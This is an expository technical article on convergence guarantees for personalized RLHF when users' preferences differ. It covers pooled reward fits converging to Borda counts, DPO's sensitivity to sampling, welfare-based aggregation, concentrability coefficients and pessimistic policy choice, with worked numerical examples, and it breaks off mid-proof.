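# Convergence guarantees for personalized RLHF when users' preferences differ

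## Learning from many users, and three meanings of convergence

Methods for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) train a language model to give each person the answers they prefer. Ordinary RLHF uses people's judgements of a model's outputs to train one model for everybody. The personalized version learns a separate scoring function, or a separate model, for each user or group of users. The theory is recent. When Park, Liu and colleagues wrote *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024), they knew of no earlier analysis with guarantees for feedback from people who differ, apart from independent work that appeared while they were writing. Researchers have since proved several results that they call convergence, but they use the word for different things, and proving one does not establish the others.

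### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text and to imitate answers written by people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that developers train the model further because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate. So annotators read a prompt $x$ with two responses and pick the one they prefer. From these choices, developers fit a reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ that scores a response $y$ to the prompt $x$. They then adjust the policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, to produce responses with higher scores.

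The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. When one response's reward is higher by 2, it has an 88% chance of being preferred. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change any of these probabilities, so we can learn only differences in reward from comparisons.

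Developers fit the reward by maximum likelihood, choosing the function that makes the observed choices most probable. Suppose one person compares responses A and B ten times and picks A seven times. With $\Delta = r(A) - r(B)$, the log-likelihood is $7\log\sigma(\Delta) + 3\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. It peaks where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$, which gives $\Delta = \log(7/3) \approx 0.85$. If the person picked A in 70% of $n$ comparisons, the estimate would be the same, with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n \cdot 0.7 \cdot 0.3}$. That is 0.69 after ten comparisons, 0.22 after a hundred and 0.07 after a thousand.

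A real reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it uses features, a vector of $d$ numbers that the language model computes from a prompt and a response. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. Liu and colleagues list $d$ as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. If the features are fixed, fitting the weights by maximum likelihood is logistic regression on the differences between feature vectors. In practice, developers usually train the features as well.

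The last step needs a brake. A learned reward is imperfect, and a policy that maximizes it without restraint may find responses that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model they started from:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\tau$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference. The exact solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\tau)$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If the reference policy gives A and B equal chances and $\Delta = 0.85$, the solution produces A 70% of the time at $\tau = 1$, 84% at $\tau = 0.5$ and more than 99.9% at $\tau = 0.1$.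 Developers cannot compute this rescaling over all possible texts, so they approximate the solution with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula to write the reward in terms of the policy, and fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### N users, N rewards

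Everything above assumes that all annotators share one reward. They can still differ in reliability. A careless annotator may choose closer to random, and a model can account for this by multiplying the common reward by a reliability factor for each person. Differences in what people want require a different model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) give the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A single reward fitted to both users scores the two responses about equally and satisfies neither user.

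Personalized RLHF gives each user $i$ a reward $r_i$ and applies the Bradley–Terry model to each user separately, with $P_i(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma(r_i(x,y) - r_i(x,y'))$. There are $N$ users with $n$ comparisons each, for a total of $Nn$ comparisons. Some methods assume that users differ only in how they weight a shared set of $k$ features, where $k$ is much smaller than the raw feature dimension $d$.

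But $n$ is small. Lee and colleagues point out that users have 5.7 conversations on average in PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on the responses of several language models. That is too little data to estimate 4,096 weights. The useful theorems are therefore about how much a learner can infer about one user from another user's comparisons.

Methods also differ in what they personalize. Some personalize only the reward. A developer can then train a policy on that reward, or keep the existing policy, generate several responses at the time of use and return the one that the user's reward ranks highest. Park and colleagues compute a policy for each user. Because fine-tuning a large model for every person may be impractical, they also analyse a version with one policy per cluster of users. A guarantee for the reward does not automatically hold for the policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023),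 in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, construct a case with four possible responses in which the reward fit converges on the logged comparisons, but the policy that follows the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for every sample size above one.

The information available to the learner matters as much. In most of the theory, each comparison is recorded with the identity of the user who made it. Group labels, such as region or profession, would allow one reward per group. The clustering method of Park and colleagues uses identities without labels and infers the groups from users' choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes an unknown population of human types and studies whether one model can infer a new person's reward from a few of that person's comparisons. Even this requires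 knowing which comparisons came from the same person. Without identities or labels, the learner cannot distinguish whether conflicting choices came from two people who disagree or one person who is inconsistent.

### Three claims under one name

*Statistical* convergence means that the distance between the best-fitting reward and the true one shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate. *Optimization* convergence means that, with the data fixed, the successive parameters produced by training approach the best fit. *Online* convergence applies to a system that serves people while it learns. It means that regret, the total reward lost over all rounds by not giving each user the best response, grows ever more slowly or stops growing. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, proves a result of this last type. If the users are diverse enough in a precise sense, expected regret stays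 below a fixed bound however many rounds pass. If they are not, every learner in a broad class accumulates regret at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Three learners in a toy case show that none of these implies another. One user prefers response A to response B with probability 0.7, so the true difference in reward is 0.85. In each round the system serves one of the two responses and then asks the user to compare them.

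- **The learner that stops asking.** It collects ten comparisons, in which A happens to win only four (this has a probability of about 4%), and then trains to perfection. The parameters converge to the best fit, $\log(4/6) \approx -0.41$, to as many decimals as anyone likes. The sign is wrong. The learner serves B forever and loses 0.85 per round.
- **The learner that flips a coin.** It keeps collecting comparisons and computes the exact fit after every round, so its estimate converges to 0.85. But it chooses what to serve at random. It loses 0.42 per round on average, or about 424 after a thousand rounds.
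- **The learner that barely trains.** It keeps collecting comparisons, but after each round it takes a single gradient step of size 0.1 from zero and serves whichever response the result favours. Its estimate settles near $0.1 \times (0.7 - 0.5) = 0.02$, far from the best fit and from the truth. The sign, however, is soon right. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, the chance that A has won at most half of $t$ comparisons is at most $e^{-0.08t}$. Summed over all rounds, this allows about 13 wrong choices in expectation and a total regret of about 11, however long the system runs.

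The barely trained learner also shows that the statistical claim can hold when the optimization claim fails. The exact fit to its data converges to 0.85, as a theorem about maximum likelihood guarantees, but the learner never computes that fit.

The published theorems have the same gap. Kang assumes that the learner finds the exact best fit after every round, so the result does not cover a partly trained neural network. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove how many comparisons their method needs. They also remark that one step of the method, searching for the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible reward, is computationally hard in general.

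Papers also define regret differently. Kang calculates it for the response that the current estimate ranks highest, although the policy also samples other responses. By this definition, the coin-flipping learner has bounded regret because its estimate soon ranks A first, even though the user still receives B half the time.

### How to read a bound

The statistical result of Zhu and colleagues for a single reward is a good specimen. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of the maximum-likelihood weights, measured along the directions in which the logged comparisons vary, is at most

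$$C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

The *rate* is how fast the bound falls as $n$ grows. Here it is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the bound takes four times the data. If we ignore $C$, $\gamma$ and the last term, the bound for eight features at $\delta = 0.05$ is 0.23 with 200 comparisons and 0.12 with 800. With 4,096 features, a single user would have to make about 75,000 comparisons for the bound to reach 0.23.

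The *constants* are everything that multiplies the rate. $C$ is a universal number that the theorem does not specify. $\gamma$ equals $1/(2 + e^{-LB} + e^{LB})$, where $L$ and $B$ cap the lengths of the feature vectors and the weights. This is the value of $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ at a reward difference of $LB$, and it is small when $LB$ is large because a choice with a nearly certain outcome provides little information. Raising $LB$ from 1 to 5 multiplies the bound by about 30 and the number of comparisons needed by about 875. Even a bound with a fast rate can have unfavorable constants. Kang shows that when each user's best response beats the runner-up by a fixed margin, expected loss falls exponentially in the number of logged comparisons, which is far faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. But with plausible numbers in the exponent (pairwise choices, rewards between −1 and 1, and a gap of 0.1 in average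 log-likelihood between the truth and any reward that leads to worse recommendations), each halving of the bound takes roughly 64,000 further comparisons. Bounds like these are therefore more useful for understanding how data needs scale than for deciding how many comparisons to collect.

The *error floor* is the part that does not shrink. In the formula above, it is $\lambda B^2$, where $\lambda$ is a small regularization term for directions without data. If $\lambda B^2$ stays at 0.01, the square root never falls below 0.1. This floor is harmless because $\lambda$ can shrink as $n$ grows. Other floors come from a mismatch between the model and the users, and more comparisons do not remove them.

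The phrase *with probability at least $1-\delta$* refers to chance in the data, meaning which comparisons entered the log and how people happened to choose. It does not mean that a fraction $1-\delta$ of the users are well served. Raising the confidence level loosens the bound only slightly, because $\delta$ enters through a logarithm. In the eight-feature case, going from 95% to 99.9% raises the bound from 0.23 to 0.27. A guarantee for all users at once loosens the bound a little more. Park and colleagues obtain one by replacing $\log(1/\delta)$ with $\log(N/\delta)$, which for a thousand users at $\delta = 0.05$ means 9.9 instead of 3.0.

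### Realizability and covering numbers

Almost every such theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the true rewards lie in the class of functions the learner is fitting. If the class contains only functions of a response's length, and a user cares about accuracy, even unlimited data will yield only the best available function of length. With many users the assumption is more demanding, because the class has to contain all $N$ rewards together. In Park and colleagues' setting, every user's reward must be a weighted sum of the same $k$ features.

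A larger class makes realizability more plausible but fitting harder, since more functions can match the data by chance. Covering numbers measure this difficulty. The covering number of a class at resolution $\varepsilon$ is the length of the shortest list of functions such that every member of the class lies within $\varepsilon$ of one on the list. A proof can then bound the probability that the data fail to rule out each bad function on the list, and add up these probabilities. The resulting bound grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

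For a finite class, the list is at most as long as the class itself. For a single weight between −1 and 1, ten points suffice at resolution 0.1. For $d$ such weights at the same resolution, $10^d$ points suffice, and the logarithm is $2.3d$. So for linear rewards, the logarithm of the covering number is the number of parameters, up to a slowly growing factor. Zhan and colleagues prove this for the bracketing number, which counts the pairs of upper and lower functions needed to enclose every function in the class. It is of the same order as the covering number for pairwise choices. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) relies on the same measure for online learning. In Zhan and colleagues' bound, the logarithm replaces the $d$ of the linear case, which extends the guarantee to other reward classes, including neural networks. For $N$ users with separate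 linear rewards, the logarithm is about $Nd$, or four million for a thousand users with 4,096 features each.

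## What a single reward model converges to when users disagree

The simplest alternative to fitting four million weights is to ignore who made each comparison, as ordinary RLHF does, and fit one reward with $d$ weights to all $Nn$ comparisons. The statistical error is then proportional to $\sqrt{d/(Nn)}$ instead of $\sqrt{d/n}$, which makes it about 32 times smaller for a thousand users. But pooling breaks realizability when users disagree. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a mixture of different Bradley–Terry models is generally not a Bradley–Terry model, so it may be that no single reward reproduces the pooled choices. The fit still converges, but the limit may not match any user's reward, and it can rank two responses in the opposite order from the average of users' rewards.

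### A 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of users prefer response A to response B by 2 reward units, and the other 40% prefer B to A by 5. If each comparison comes from a random user, the share that A wins tends to

$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-5) \approx 0.528 + 0.003 = 0.531.$$

The pooled fit matches A's 53.1% share of comparisons by giving A a reward $\log(0.531/0.469) \approx 0.125$ higher than B's. No user has that reward difference. The average difference across users is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 5 = -0.8$, which puts B ahead.

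More data makes the fitted reward more likely to rank A above B, even though B has the higher average reward. With 100 comparisons, B wins more often than A about 23% of the time, so the fit sometimes ranks them correctly by chance. With 10,000 comparisons, this practically never happens. Policy training then amplifies the mistake. If the reference policy gives A and B equal chances and $\tau = 0.1$, training on the pooled reward leads to a policy that produces A 78% of the time, compared with 0.03% for the average reward.

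This happens because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends, so a user who prefers B by 5 already chooses it 99.3% of the time. Raising the minority's preference for B from 5 to 50 would lower A's share only from 0.531 to 0.528, and A would still win. Pooling averages users' choice probabilities rather than their rewards, so Lee and colleagues' statement that a shared reward collapses towards the average user is true of choices but not of rewards.

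### The Borda count

With three or more responses, the fit has to compromise between pairs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which compromise it reaches. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward that can take any value on each response. The fitted reward then ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability of winning against a random response:

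$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} P(a \succ b).$$

Here $m$ is the number of responses, and $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of comparisons between $a$ and $b$, pooled across users, in which $a$ was chosen, with $P(a \succ a) = 1/2$. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

The proof uses the fact that the slope of the likelihood is zero at the best fit. For each response $a$, this means

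$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b).$$

So the fitted model reproduces each response's total wins, but not its wins against each other response. The left side increases with $\hat r(a)$, so a response with more wins must get a higher reward. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) derives the same equations for a regularized fit, with an extra term proportional to the reward.

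Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward, even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average reward in every pair. In their example, users always choose the response with the higher reward. The last column gives the fit without regularization ($c = 0$).

| Response | Reward for 60% of users | For 30% | For 10% | Average reward | Borda count | Pooled fit |
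|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| $b$ | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| $c$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

Response $a$ beats $b$ in 60% of choices and has more than twice $b$'s average reward. But $b$ beats $c$ in 90% of choices, while $a$ beats $c$ in only 60%, so the fitted model ranks $b$ above $a$ and predicts that $a$ beats $b$ 46% of the time. When users choose without error, each user's contribution to a response's Borda count is the share of responses it beats in their own ranking, so a first-place response with a reward of 10 counts no more than any other first-place response. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, since it may be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

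DPO has the same limit. Shirali and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the ratio of the DPO policy to the reference policy ranks responses by their Borda count against the distribution of responses the developer sampled. The ranking can therefore change with the sampling, even if every response is well covered. In one of their examples, two equally common types of user give three responses rewards of (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4), so the second response has the highest average. DPO ranks the second response above the first if the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two share the rest equally, but reverses that order if the third makes up 4%. In another example, one type of user loves long summaries, one loves short ones and one slightly prefers medium ones. DPO favours the medium summaries, which have the lowest average reward.

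To see how common this sensitivity is, Shirali and colleagues estimated group rewards from the answers to 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing the sampling distribution could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top choice for 136. For half of the affected questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. These rewards come from multiple-choice answers rather than comparisons of model responses, so the percentages may not apply to chatbots.

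Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound how much average reward pooling can lose. They give each user utilities between 0 and 1 and multiply them by $\beta$ to obtain rewards, so $\beta$ is the largest possible reward difference. With unlimited data and no penalty for leaving the reference policy, the best achievable average utility is at most

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\right)^2$$

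times what pooling achieves. This is 1.17 at $\beta = 1$, 6.4 at $\beta = 5$ and 25 at $\beta = 10$. In the 60/40 case, if each user's less preferred response has utility zero and $\beta = 5$, the average utility is 0.40 for B and 0.24 for A, a ratio of 1.67.

If the policy has to stay near the reference policy, the worst case grows exponentially in $\beta$. In Gölz and colleagues' construction, one response appears in nearly all comparisons, but the reference policy almost never produces it. The fitted reward model is accurate for pairs that include this response but misranks the two responses that the policy can actually choose between. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly pooling can perform when the compared responses are sampled from the reference policy.

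### What a consistent method needs to know

A better algorithm cannot solve this with the same data, because a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.125 produces the same anonymous choices as the 60/40 population. Any algorithm must give the same answer for both, although the average reward difference is 0.125 in the first and −0.8 in the 60/40 population. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with only two users and unlimited comparisons, every algorithm's estimate of the average reward is arbitrarily far off for some pair of users. They note that this does not contradict earlier positive results, which need enough different responses to identify the mixture. Gölz and colleagues show that with one comparison per user and many responses, no method can guarantee a ratio below the square root of their bound, or 2.5 at $\beta = 5$. One method that reaches this limit, Nash learning from human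 feedback, looks for a policy that no allowed alternative beats in pairwise choices, but it would still choose A in the 60/40 case.

Some information about annotators is therefore necessary. The least that Shirali and colleagues find useful is pairs of comparisons that the same unnamed person made. With these, a learner can estimate how much reward differences vary between users and add a correction to the DPO likelihood:

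$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[\sigma(\Delta_i)\big] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_i(\Delta_i).$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is user $i$'s reward difference and $\bar\Delta$ is the average. Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. The approximation works best when users differ mildly. In the 60/40 case, the first term alone predicts that A wins 31% of choices, but A actually wins 53%. Adding the correction with the true variance of 11.8 raises the prediction too far, to 79%. Shirali and colleagues' variance estimator relies on a similar approximation and would return 4.0 here, which happens to give a closer prediction of 47%.

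The average reward difference between two responses can be recovered exactly if one person of every type judges every pair and only the unanimous verdicts are kept. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user of type $i$ picks A over B with odds $e^{\Delta_i}$, where $\Delta_i$ is that type's reward for A minus its reward for B. Multiplying across types, the odds that everyone picks A rather than everyone picking B are $e^{\sum_i \Delta_i}$, which depends only on the average difference and the number of types.

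This approach discards a great deal of data. Suppose there are five equally common types, three with a difference of 2 and two with a difference of −5. All five agree about once in 590 rounds of judging, so each usable data point requires about 2,900 judgements. When they agree, they pick B about 55 ($e^4$) times as often as A, which correctly implies an average difference of $-4/5 = -0.8$. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every consistent loss that trains the policy directly in this way must discard the pairs on which types disagree.

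In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated user types who cared about length, a pooled reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs and pooled DPO on 67.4%. The unanimous-verdict loss raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. But the experimenters resampled the simulated judgements until all three types agreed, so the comparison leaves out the effort of getting agreement from people. Shirali and colleagues suggest that it is more practical to learn a separate reward for each type, average these rewards, and relabel the data with the average. This uses every comparison but requires enough data to learn each type's reward.

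### Several rewards and a welfare function

Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, also learn rewards separately before combining them. They argue that one reward function cannot balance several parties. In their example, half the users give A, C and B rewards of 1, $1-\epsilon$ and 0, and the other half swap the rewards for A and B. If people always choose the option with the higher reward, every pair splits evenly and the pooled fit gives all three the same reward. Picking at random then yields less than 2/3 on average, while the compromise C yields $1-\epsilon$. The example depends on choices without error. If choices instead follow the Bradley–Terry model with $\epsilon = 0.1$, C beats each of the others 59% of the time, and the pooled fit ranks C highest. Noise helps here because the choice frequencies then reflect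 how strongly people feel, provided the reward differences are small.

Their method jointly fits all users' rewards as weighted sums of $k$ shared features and builds a confidence region around each user's weights. It then chooses the policy with the highest welfare under the least favourable rewards in those regions. Welfare can be the sum of users' rewards (utilitarian), the product of their gains over their worst response (Nash), or the gain of the worst-off user (leximin). In the 60/40 case, the sum selects B. The other two rules give both responses zero welfare because each is some user's worst, so these rules yield a choice only if the policy can randomize between responses.

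Shirali and colleagues object to such rules in general because comparisons determine each user's rewards only up to an added constant, and adding 10 to all of one user's rewards can change which response has the highest product or minimum. They prove that if the combined reward of a response depends only on users' rewards for that response, then only a weighted sum, up to a constant, gives a well-defined ranking. Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring each reward relative to that of the user's worst response, but then adding one terrible response to the list can change which of the others wins.

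For all three welfare functions, the loss compared with the best policy is at most a constant times

$$N\,C^* \sqrt{\frac{k^2}{n} + \frac{d k^2 \log d + k\log(N/\delta)}{Nn}},$$

where $C^*$ is large when the logged comparisons cover the relevant responses poorly. For the utilitarian sum, those are the responses of the best policy. The Nash and leximin rules also need coverage of each user's worst response. The factor $N$ is natural for a sum over users, and dividing by it gives the average loss per user.

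The first term inside the root comes from estimating each user's own weights and does not shrink as more users join. The second comes from estimating the shared features and is divided among the users. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $k = 8$, and ignoring constants, the two terms add up to about $2{,}245/n$ for a thousand users and $86/n$ for 100,000, compared with $4{,}096/n$ for separate fits. Sharing features therefore reduces the data needed from each user by less than half with a thousand users, and by a factor of nearly 50 with 100,000. But the proof also requires $n$ to be much larger than $d$, so the theorem applies only once each user has made many thousands of comparisons. Sharing features was supposed to make that unnecessary.

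### When pooling is the better choice

Pooling preserves unanimous preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user who prefers $a$ to $b$ is also more likely to choose $a$ over any third response than to choose $b$ over it. So if every user prefers $a$ to $b$, $a$ has the higher Borda count however the developer samples the other responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling also recovers the order of average rewards when users' deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution. These conditions make disagreement about any pair symmetric around the average. The 60/40 case lacks this symmetry, since the majority deviates by +2.8 and the minority by −4.2. When preferences are mild, pooling loses little whatever their pattern. At $\beta = 1$, Gölz and colleagues' bound guarantees 85% of the best average utility if the policy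 is free to move away from the reference policy.

Pooling can give lower error than fitting each user separately, even when the developer wants to serve each user individually, because its variance is lower. Let $s$ be the typical gap between one user's reward differences and the pooled ones. With $d$ features, $N$ users and $n$ comparisons per user, the mean squared error is about $4d/n$ for a separate fit and $s^2 + 4d/(Nn)$ for the pooled fit when choices are close to 50/50. With eight features, a thousand users and $s = 0.5$ (enough to turn a 50% preference into 62%), the pooled error stays near 0.25. The separate error is 0.64 after 50 comparisons per user, matches the pooled error after about 128, and falls to 0.06 after 500. Users in PRISM have too few conversations to reach 128 comparisons, even if each conversation yields several.

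The break-even point falls quickly as disagreement grows. In the 60/40 case, if each user compares A and B five times, the response they pick more often is their true favourite at least 98% of the time. The pooled model ranks the two correctly for only 60% of users, however many comparisons it is trained on.

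## From a learned reward to a personalized policy

Error bounds for a reward model, pooled or personal, limit its average error over the logged comparisons. A response that rarely appears in the log barely affects this average, even if its score is very wrong. Policy training favors the responses that score highest, including rare ones, so a reward model can be accurate on the log and still lead to a bad policy.

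Suppose a user has compared A with B 9,999 times and A with C once, and the user's true reward for A is 1 higher than for B or C. C wins its only comparison with probability 27%, and if it does, the fit raises C's reward as far as the class of functions allows. If the class caps reward differences at 4, the fit puts C 4 above A when it should be 1 below. That is a squared error of 25 on one comparison in 10,000, so the root-mean-square error over the log is only 0.05. But a policy that serves the top-scoring response then always serves C, which gives the user 1 less reward than A. The expected loss is about 0.27, and more comparisons of A with B will not reduce it.

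In the four-response example from Zhu and colleagues, the policy that picks the response with the highest fitted score stays at least 0.1 short of the best policy, even as the reward fit converges. On the same data, a policy that discounts rarely logged responses comes within a constant multiple of $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the best, so the comparisons contain enough information to choose well.

### The concentrability coefficient

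Park and colleagues measure coverage separately for each user. Let $r_i$ be user $i$'s true reward and $r$ any candidate reward in the class. The candidate's error on a pair of responses is

$$e_r(y,y') = \big(r_i(y) - r_i(y')\big) - \big(r(y) - r(y')\big).$$

The first response in each logged pair comes from a distribution $\mu_0$ and the second from $\mu_1$. Let $\pi_i$ be the target policy, usually the best policy for user $i$. With $\mu_1$ as the baseline for comparison, the concentrability coefficient is

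$$C_i = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_r \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_i,\,y'\sim\mu_1}\big[e_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu_0,\,y'\sim\mu_1}\big[e_r(y,y')^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

The numerator is how much the candidate reward underestimates the value of the target policy relative to the baseline. The denominator is the candidate's root-mean-square error on logged pairs. So by definition, a candidate with error $\varepsilon$ on those pairs underestimates the target policy's relative value by at most $C_i\,\varepsilon$.

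The coefficient has a simple upper limit. The average of an error is at most its root mean square, and we can turn an average over $\pi_i$ into an average over $\mu_0$ by weighting each response by $\pi_i(y)/\mu_0(y)$. Replacing these weights with the largest of them gives

$$C_i \le \sqrt{\max_y \frac{\pi_i(y)}{\mu_0(y)}}.$$

Suppose that a user's preferred style makes up 1% of the first responses in the log and never appears among the second ones, while the best policy for this user always uses it. If the policy's responses otherwise resemble the logged ones in that style, the ratio is 100 and the coefficient is at most 10. A reward that is wrong by $\varepsilon$ on this style and right everywhere else reaches this limit, because its error is $\varepsilon$ on the target policy but $\sqrt{0.01\,\varepsilon^2} = 0.1\varepsilon$ on the log. Since reward error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, offsetting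 a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many comparisons. If the learner already knows the $k = 8$ shared features, the reward error is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. Ignoring constants, the resulting bound on the loss, $C_i\sqrt{k/n}$, reaches 0.5 after 32 comparisons when the coefficient is 1, and after 3,200 when it is 10. If the style makes up 1% of both the first and the second responses, about twice as many pairs are informative, so the coefficient is about 7 and offsetting it takes about 50 times as many comparisons.

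No algorithm can remove this factor in general. Park and colleagues prove that among problems whose coefficients are at most $\Lambda$, there are some on which every method loses at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{k/n}$. This is a worst-case bound, so a particular user may be easier to serve.

The density ratio is also too gloomy when the reward class lets the learner generalize from one response to another. For linear rewards, the coefficient is at most

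$$\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_{\pi_i} - v)\big\|,$$

where $\bar\phi_{\pi_i}$ is the average feature vector of the target policy's responses, $v$ is that of the baseline, and $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the feature differences $z$ between logged pairs. Subtracting $v$ matters because comparisons provide no information about a feature that all responses share. Take a reward that is proportional to length. If the two responses in a logged pair typically differ by 100 words, and the target policy writes answers 200 words shorter than the baseline, the coefficient is 2. It stays 2 even if the log contains no answer that short, in which case the density ratio is infinite. But this relies entirely on realizability. If the user likes short answers only down to some length, the small coefficient is an artefact of the wrong class.

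### Majority and minority users in one log

In Park and colleagues' setting, every user compares pairs of responses from the same two distributions, but coverage differs between users because their target policies differ. If half of the first responses in these pairs are formal and 1% are casual, a user who always wants formal answers has a coverage coefficient of at most 1.4. A user who always wants casual answers can have a coefficient of 10, and would then need about 50 times as many comparisons for the same bound.

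Recruiting more users does little about this. In Park and colleagues' analysis, more users reduce the error in the shared features if the users' weights spread over all of those features. But $C_i$ also multiplies the error in the user's own weights, which only that user's comparisons reduce. A few users with large coefficients can also loosen a bound on everyone's combined loss. Park and colleagues' bound on total loss, which does not require this spread of weights, multiplies the reward error by the largest coefficient of any user. If 990 users have a coefficient of 1.4 and ten have a coefficient of 10, the bound is the same as if all thousand had 10. Zhong and colleagues, who choose one policy for all users, also take a maximum over users. For the Nash rule, each user's comparisons must cover the policy with the highest true welfare, the user's worst response, and the response that the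 pessimistic estimate ranks worst for that user.

Changing the mix of responses in the log is much easier than collecting 100 times as much data. If the developer raises the share of casual responses from 1% to 20%, the density ratio falls from 100 to 5. If formal responses drop from 50% to 40% to make room, the coefficient for users who want formal responses rises only from 1.4 to 1.6. The developer doesn't have to know in advance which users prefer which style. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for pairs whose feature difference is poorly covered by past comparisons.

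### Choosing a policy pessimistically

When the log is fixed, the theory relies on pessimism. In Park and colleagues' algorithm, the learner first fits the shared features and all users' weights by maximum likelihood, and then does the following for each user:

1. **Build a confidence set.** The learner keeps every reward whose predicted differences on the user's logged pairs are close to those of the fit, in mean square. The theorem sets the allowed distance so that the true reward is in the set with high probability.
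2. **Find the worst case.** For each candidate policy, the learner finds the reward in the set that gives this policy the lowest value relative to the baseline.
3. **Maximize.** The learner picks the policy whose worst-case value is highest.

For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues give the worst case in closed form:

$$(\bar\phi_\pi - v)^\top\hat\theta \;-\; f\,\big\|(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)\big\|.$$

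The first term is the policy's value under the fitted weights $\hat\theta$. The second is the radius $f$ of the confidence set times a measure of how poorly the logged data cover the policy.

Suppose A is the baseline, and one user has compared B with A 900 times and C with A nine times. B won 560 times, so its estimated lead over A is 0.50. C won seven times, so its estimated lead is 1.25. In this simple case, the second term is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$ after $m$ comparisons. Let it be $4/\sqrt{m}$, which is about two standard errors when choices are close to even. The worst-case lead is then $0.50 - 0.13 = 0.37$ for B and $1.25 - 1.33 = -0.08$ for C, so the pessimistic learner serves B even though C has the higher estimate. It would switch to C once C had about 21 comparisons in total at the same win rate.

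Pessimism prevents bad guesses about rare responses by favouring common ones, which disadvantages people with unusual tastes. If the user really does prefer C by 1.25, the pessimistic learner serves the second-best response until the log contains more of C.

The proof that only the target policy needs coverage is short. Write $V(\pi; r)$ for a policy's value relative to the baseline under reward $r$, and $L(\pi)$ for its worst case over the confidence set. If the true reward $r_i$ is in the set, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies $V(\hat\pi; r_i) \ge L(\hat\pi)$. Also, $L(\hat\pi) \ge L(\pi_i)$, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst case of all policies. Therefore

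$$V(\pi_i; r_i) - V(\hat\pi; r_i) \;\le\; V(\pi_i; r_i) - L(\pi_i) \;\le\; C_i\,\varepsilon_i,$$

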